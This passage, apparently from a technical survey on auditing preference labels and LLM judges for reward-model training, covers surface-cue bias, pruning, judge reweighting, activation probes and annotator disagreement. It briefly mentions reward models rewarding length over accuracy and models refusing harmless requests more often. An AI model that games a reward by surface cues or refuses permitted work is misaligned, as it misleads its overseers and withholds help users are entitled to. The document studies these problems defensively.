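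Excluding labels in smaller groups discards fewer good ones, but there is less evidence about each group. An auditor has little evidence that a single surprising label is wrong, but can get a usable error rate by checking 200 labels of the same kind. Excluding individual items works best when several people have judged every item. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of models that judge answers about images, had three experts compare each pair of responses. It dropped pairs on which all three disagreed (one preferred the first response, one the second, and one called it a tie) and pairs that most of them called a tie.

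Labels that fail for one purpose may still be useful for another. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), a small LLM judge labelled pairs of solutions to competitive programming problems. Its kappa with the reference judge was only 0.388, and its errors favoured one direction by 61 to 1. The researchers rejected the labels and replaced the judge with a model that imitated the reference judge. They used this model only for rough sorting.

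*GroundedGEO* (2026), a study of rankings in AI search, fixed in advance how well an LLM judge had to agree with human labels. The judge failed, and the researchers did not lower the threshold, even though the judge's verdicts improved the rankings in useful ways. They recommend setting requirements for both agreement and results in advance. A chatbot developer could likewise require both a low rate of expert corrections and a good result from a trial training run.

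### A worked case

Suppose a developer has 10,000 preference pairs whose labels should record which response is more accurate, but an audit has shown that the annotators favour long, well-formatted responses. A stronger model with access to reference answers picks the more accurate response in each pair, and a surrogate picks the one with more of the favoured surface cues. They choose different responses in 2,500 pairs.

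The gate requires experts to check 200 random pairs from each group. If the confidence interval for the share of labels they overturn is entirely below 15%, the developer uses that group's labels. If it is entirely above 15%, the experts relabel the group. They overturn 40% of the sampled labels where the two picks conflict, with a margin of error of about 7 points, and 8% of the rest, with a margin of about 4 points. The experts therefore relabel the 2,500 conflicting pairs, and the developer uses the existing labels for the other 7,500.

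If those shares hold for the whole set, 1,000 of the conflicting pairs and 600 of the others have wrong labels, which is 16% of the total. The table compares the options, assuming the experts are always right.

| Action | Pairs left | Wrong labels | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use everything | 10,000 | 1,600 | 16% |
| Reverse the 2,500 conflicting labels | 10,000 | 2,100 | 21% |
| Relabel a random 2,500 | 10,000 | 1,200 | 12% |
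| Exclude the 2,500 conflicting pairs | 7,500 | 600 | 8% |
| Relabel the 2,500 conflicting pairs | 10,000 | 600 | 6% |

Experts correct about 40 labels for every 100 conflicting pairs they check, but only 16 for every 100 pairs chosen at random. Reversing the conflicting labels without checking them raises the error rate, because 60% of them were right. Experts also make mistakes, and if they were wrong on 10% of the pairs they relabelled, the error rate in the last row would be 8.5%.

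Excluding the conflicting pairs looks almost as good as relabelling them and costs nothing, but it leaves 7,500 pairs in which the response with more of the surface cues is always the one that the stronger model rates more accurate. A reward model could fit these labels just as well by rewarding length and formatting instead of accuracy. Only the conflicting pairs can train it to distinguish the two, so they are worth the experts' time.

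Developers often have no inexpensive quality check for dividing the pairs like this. *AURA* (2026) instead estimates the probability that a human would agree with each of an LLM judge's verdicts, starting from a set of verdicts the developer already trusts. People then review only some of the pairs. If the trusted set contains no examples of some kind of error, the estimates may miss it, so part of the review budget should still go to randomly chosen pairs.

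### Removing the pairs that give the answer away

In TruthfulQA, where true answers contain more negative words than false ones, the labels are correct but surface cues predict them too well. Namjoo and colleagues developed a procedure called Audit-Prune for such benchmarks. It removes the pairs that most strengthen the pattern:

1. Fit a logistic regression that separates true from false answers by their six surface features, and measure its area under the ROC curve on held-out pairs.
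2. Give each pair a score for how strongly it follows the general pattern.
3. Remove the pair with the highest score and refit the regression.
4. Repeat until the area under the curve is at or below a target. The researchers chose 0.53.
5. Go back through the removed pairs and restore any that can return without exceeding the target.

The score of pair $i$ is

$$b_i = \sum_{f \in F_i} |\beta_f|\,|\Delta_{i,f}|$$

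where $\beta_f$ is the regression's weight on feature $f$ and $\Delta_{i,f}$ is the standardised difference between the true and false answers. $F_i$ contains only the features on which the pair follows the general pattern. Suppose the weight on negative words is 0.8. A pair whose true answer has 1.5 standard deviations more of them gets 1.2 points, while a pair whose false answer has more gets none for that feature and is more likely to stay.

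Audit-Prune cut TruthfulQA from 790 pairs to 476 and lowered the area under the curve from 0.715 to 0.528, close to chance. Refitting after every removal matters because the pattern changes as pairs are removed. When the researchers ranked all the pairs once and removed them in that order, they could not get the area below 0.583. AFLite, an older method that removes the pairs a set of classifiers classifies most easily, left an area of 0.603 at the same dataset size.

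The procedure removed pairs until this score fell, so the 0.528 is not an independent test. Namjoo and colleagues therefore also trained nine simple classifiers to recognise true answers, using representations of the text from existing language models. They tested the classifiers on 131 new pairs in which the false answer had the features that usually mark true ones. Average accuracy was 49% after training on all of TruthfulQA, 43% after training on random sets of 476 pairs and 59% after training on the pruned 476. On 131 ordinary pairs, the averages were 63%, 61% and 61%. Pruning thus lowered accuracy on ordinary pairs by only about two points and made the classifiers harder to mislead, although 59% is still not much better than guessing.

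Preference labels need more care than this benchmark because some are wrong. When the longer answer won, the label may be correct and easy, or it may be wrong, and Audit-Prune would give it the same score in both cases.

### Changing how a judge's verdict is formed

Some LLM judges correctly identify which response is more accurate but give accuracy too little weight. For these judges, Cao and colleagues kept each judge's 87 attribute comparisons and fitted new weights to predict the reference labels. They used three quarters of the pairs from each of 17 sources for fitting and the rest for testing. Average agreement with the reference labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%.

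Part of that gain came from RM-Bench, where the sampled pairs differed so clearly in style that the attributes could predict the labels almost perfectly for several judges. Without RM-Bench, the average gain was 3.99 points.

The method doesn't need many labels. On the three sources examined more closely, the improvement levelled off after 128 to 256 labels. With 256 labels per source, reweighting beat fine-tuning the judge (training it further on the same labels) for all four judges tested, although fine-tuning did better for three of the four with the full training data. Computation is the larger requirement, because running 87 comparisons in both orders takes 174 calls per pair.

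Reweighting reproduces any bias in the reference labels. If those labels favour length, the new weights will too, and agreement will still rise. The reference labels therefore have to pass a separate check before reweighting.

Mukherjee and Sitaram tried to improve on the judge's verdicts by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the human label from the judge's activations (the numbers it computes internally). To show when this is worthwhile, they proposed a surface-confound score, defined as how often a classifier given only the lengths of the responses correctly predicts the human label. Across eight benchmarks, the rank correlation between this score and the probe's advantage over the judge's verdict was 0.90.

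The table gives averages for 50 judges on five of the benchmarks. LLMBar is a benchmark designed so that the worse answer looks better. The last two columns show the accuracy of only the judgements the judge is most confident about, averaged over increasingly strict cut-offs.

| Benchmark | Surface-confound score | Accuracy, verdict | Accuracy, probe | Selective accuracy, verdict | Selective accuracy, probe |
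|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.96 | 62% | 84% | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| LLMBar | 0.80 | 48% | 76% | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| MT-Bench | 0.62 | 63% | 74% | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| JudgeBench | 0.52 | 52% | 54% | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| hh-rlhf | 0.49 | 55% | 56% | 0.62 | 0.59 |

On LLMBar, the judges were wrong more often on the verdicts they were most confident in than on the rest. A developer could instead use the probe's confidence to accept the clear cases and send the others to people. If the developer required 90% accuracy, they could decide every pair in RewardBench 2 this way, but would have to send every pair in the harder, more subjective sets to a person.

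Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest reading the activations when the surface-confound score is at least about 0.75, and rechecking this threshold in new settings. A high score is also a warning about the labels. On RewardBench 2 and LLMBar, the length-only classifier was more accurate than the probe, which had been trained on labels that length predicts. The probe still beat chance after the researchers removed the influence of length and other surface features, so it had also learned something else. On two sets where judges scored one answer at a time, the probe gave no reliable advantage.

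### Which remedies have improved a trained model

Better agreement with held-out labels does not guarantee a better model, and Cao and colleagues did not train a model on their reweighted labels. Mukherjee and Sitaram labelled the same pairs in three ways, trained small language models on each version and measured how often the models preferred the right answer in new pairs. On LLMBar, a model with 1.5 billion parameters preferred the right answer 46.3% of the time when trained on the judge's verdicts, 78.7% when trained on the probe's labels and 82.5% when trained on the original human labels.

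That test had only 80 pairs, and always choosing the shorter answer is right about 80% of the time on LLMBar. The model trained on the probe's labels could therefore have learned little more than to prefer shorter answers. With a 3-billion-parameter model, training on the probe's labels raised accuracy from 62.5% to 77.5%. On RewardBench 2, the gains were between 1 and 3 points.

Movva and colleagues corrected the preference for unsafe answers over refusals that WIMHF had found in Chatbot Arena's labels. They reversed the labels of up to 1,000 pairs with the strongest values of that feature and trained a reward model on the corrected data. Accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Guessing would score 25%, so the original reward model tended to score unsafe answers above safe ones. The relabeling did not measurably change accuracy on other subjects, such as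 mathematics and following instructions.

This is good evidence that a readable feature can locate harmful labels, but the repaired reward model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. The researchers did not train a chatbot with it, so its effect on a chatbot's answers is unknown.

Before changing labels based on a feature, a developer should check that the feature's description picks out the right items. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, an LLM described the 12 strongest features found inside a model that had read 7,008 stories. When a judge scored the stories by these descriptions, the scores correlated at most 0.11 with 11 of the features and 0.24 with the other. Removing the stories that matched the descriptions would therefore have removed mostly the wrong ones.

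*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) is the broadest comparison of how label-cleaning methods affect trained models. It applied 13 methods to four public label sets and trained Llama 3 8B, a small Meta language model, on each result. The best method overall was a committee of six reward models, which flagged a label when more than half of them scored the rejected response above the chosen one. The table shows the average score a separate reward model gave the trained models' answers.

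| Label set | No cleaning | One LLM judge, remove | Committee, remove | Committee, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | 6.00 | 6.11 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.19 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 6.93 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 5.66 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removing the flagged pairs beat reversing their labels on all four sets, and on PKU-SafeRLHF reversing them halved the score. The researchers read 50 of the flagged pairs from HelpSteer2 and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions without any product data. Neither response to these prompts was good, so reversing the label could not help. Some of the other flagged labels were right. Reversal worked for Movva and colleagues because they had evidence about why those particular labels were wrong and which answer should have won.

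The committee's advantage is less certain on some datasets than on others. With four other base models, removing the flagged pairs raised the score for all four on hh-rlhf and PKU-SafeRLHF, but lowered it for three on HelpSteer2. The scores came from another reward model, which may share preferences with the committee. Yeh and Li also report how often the new model's answers won or tied against the old model's, but two equally good models would both exceed 50% on that measure whenever there are ties.

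They conclude that removing 20–30% of the pairs works best, but their results hardly support a general rule. They tried removing 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% with two methods on four label sets, and judged the results by two measures. The best rate was 20% or 30% in only eight of the 16 comparisons, the number expected by chance.

Changing a modest number of labels can change a model's behaviour in ways that agreement figures do not show. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) compared labels from an LLM judge with labels from explicit rules on the same 443 pairs. The two agreed on 350 pairs and chose opposite responses on the other 93. Across five random starting points, models trained on the rule-based labels refused harmless requests 5.11 percentage points less often than models trained on the judge's labels, with an interval from 4.69 to 5.53. Neither set of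 labels was ground truth, and this result does not cover how the models handled harmful requests. The difference is still a reason for a gate to include a trial training run, with limits on behaviour such as needless refusals, when the developer has the resources for one.

### Replacing annotators with an LLM

A developer may want to use an LLM for all future labels. Calderon and colleagues propose the alternative annotator test for this decision. It needs at least three human annotators and usually 50 to 100 items:

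1. Leave out one annotator.
2. For each item, compare how well the LLM's verdict and that annotator's verdict match the verdicts of the remaining annotators.
3. Calculate the share of items on which the LLM matches them at least as well as the annotator does, $\rho^{\text{LLM}}$, and the share on which the annotator matches them at least as well as the LLM does, $\rho^{\text{human}}$. Ties count towards both.
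4. Test whether $\rho^{\text{LLM}} > \rho^{\text{human}} - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the LLM's lower cost.
5. Repeat for every annotator, with a correction for multiple tests. The LLM passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Calderon and colleagues recommend setting the allowance $\varepsilon$ to 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. With 0.2, an LLM can pass although it is clearly worse than an expert. If the expert does at least as well as the LLM on 85% of the items, and the LLM does at least as well as the expert on 70%, the 15-point gap is within the allowance. The choice of $\varepsilon$ largely determines whether an LLM passes. In tests of LLMs on ten datasets, nearly all passed with an $\varepsilon$ above 0.3, and nearly all failed with one below 0.05.

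At the recommended values, on eight datasets, at least one of six LLMs passed without special prompting. None passed on MT-Bench or on SummEval, a set of rated summaries. Results also varied within a dataset of skin lesion photographs, where all the LLMs passed on colour features but did less well on shape features. The researchers therefore recommend testing each domain separately.

Passing the test does not show that the human verdicts are right. The test can also pass a judge that barely distinguishes good work from bad. On SummEval, people gave 89% of the summaries the top score for consistency. Mistral 7B, a small LLM, gave top scores about as often and passed on that criterion, although its scores across all criteria correlated only 0.12 with people's. Calderon and colleagues offer a correction that gives rare scores more weight. A developer should also measure how sensitive the LLM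 is to edits that make a summary worse.

### Correct labels, dissenting annotators and gaming

Pruning predictable pairs discards good labels. All 314 pairs that Audit-Prune removed from TruthfulQA had correct labels, and many training pairs are easy because one answer is plainly better. If longer answers do tend to be more complete, a training set in which length predicts nothing misrepresents how length relates to quality. Losing good labels may be acceptable for a benchmark, but for training it is usually better to keep the easy pairs and add some in which a short, accurate answer beats a long, poor one. If new pairs are too expensive, the developer can give the predictable ones less weight instead of deleting them.

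Excluding annotators who often disagree with the others can do more harm. The careful essay marker who disagreed with two colleagues was the most accurate of the three. On questions of taste or values, there may be no single right answer. Movva and colleagues estimated that 18% of the annotators in one label set preferred paragraphs to lists, although the group as a whole strongly preferred lists. If all annotators always voted for the format they preferred, a majority vote of three random annotators would choose paragraphs only about 9% of the time. An exclusion rule based on agreement could remove the preference for paragraphs from the labels entirely.

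The stakes are higher for judgements about offensive language. Calderon and colleagues note that the one person who recognises a comment as offensive often belongs to an underrepresented group. They describe a version of their test that gives minority verdicts more weight.

Developers can distinguish dissent from carelessness by using evidence other than agreement with other annotators. They have a reason to exclude an annotator's labels if the annotator contradicts their own earlier verdicts or fails on items with established answers. If an annotator dissents consistently but does well on those items, developers have no such reason, and can instead keep the annotators' labels separate and decide openly whose judgement the model should follow. Jury learning, a method from research on content moderation, predicts how each annotator would judge an item. The developer then chooses the make-up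 of a jury and uses its predicted verdict.

Sometimes a careful annotator could defend more than one answer, which researchers call rating indeterminacy. If a form allows only one choice, annotators who accept the same two answers may pick different ones and appear to disagree. Asking them to mark every answer they consider acceptable shows how much of the disagreement is real. When both answers in a pair are acceptable, a label naming one as the winner should not count as evidence of quality.

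If a published gate shows that the auditor checks six surface features, a supplier can remove pairs until those six look harmless and leave every other cue in place. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use their audit to construct misleading items. Keeping the whole gate secret would prevent this, but outsiders could not tell whether the developer had changed the thresholds. A reasonable compromise is to publish the thresholds and actions, withhold the checked items and some of the cues, and replace the withheld items and cues after each audit. An outside auditor can keep the dated original of the full gate.

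### When to audit again

The developer should re-score the anchor set with each new version of an LLM judge before accepting its labels, even if the provider keeps the old name, because severity can change sharply between versions. If the average score has moved, or if the edits that test for surface cues now have a different effect, the developer should audit the new version separately and not pool its scores with the old ones. A change to the judge's instructions or temperature also counts as a new version.

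Each new task needs its own audit because neither faults nor repairs reliably carry over from one task to another. When Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a probe on LLMBar and applied it to RewardBench 2 without new labels, it was 29 points less accurate than the judge's own verdicts. Cao and colleagues found that wordier responses tended to win in one of their sources and lose in another, so a length weight fitted to the first would have the wrong sign for the second.

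An evaluator's error rate can also rise during training as the model's outputs change, so experts should check new pairs from the current model at the start, at fixed intervals and at the end. The gate should specify in advance both the intervals and the share of overturned labels at which training on that evaluator's verdicts must stop.
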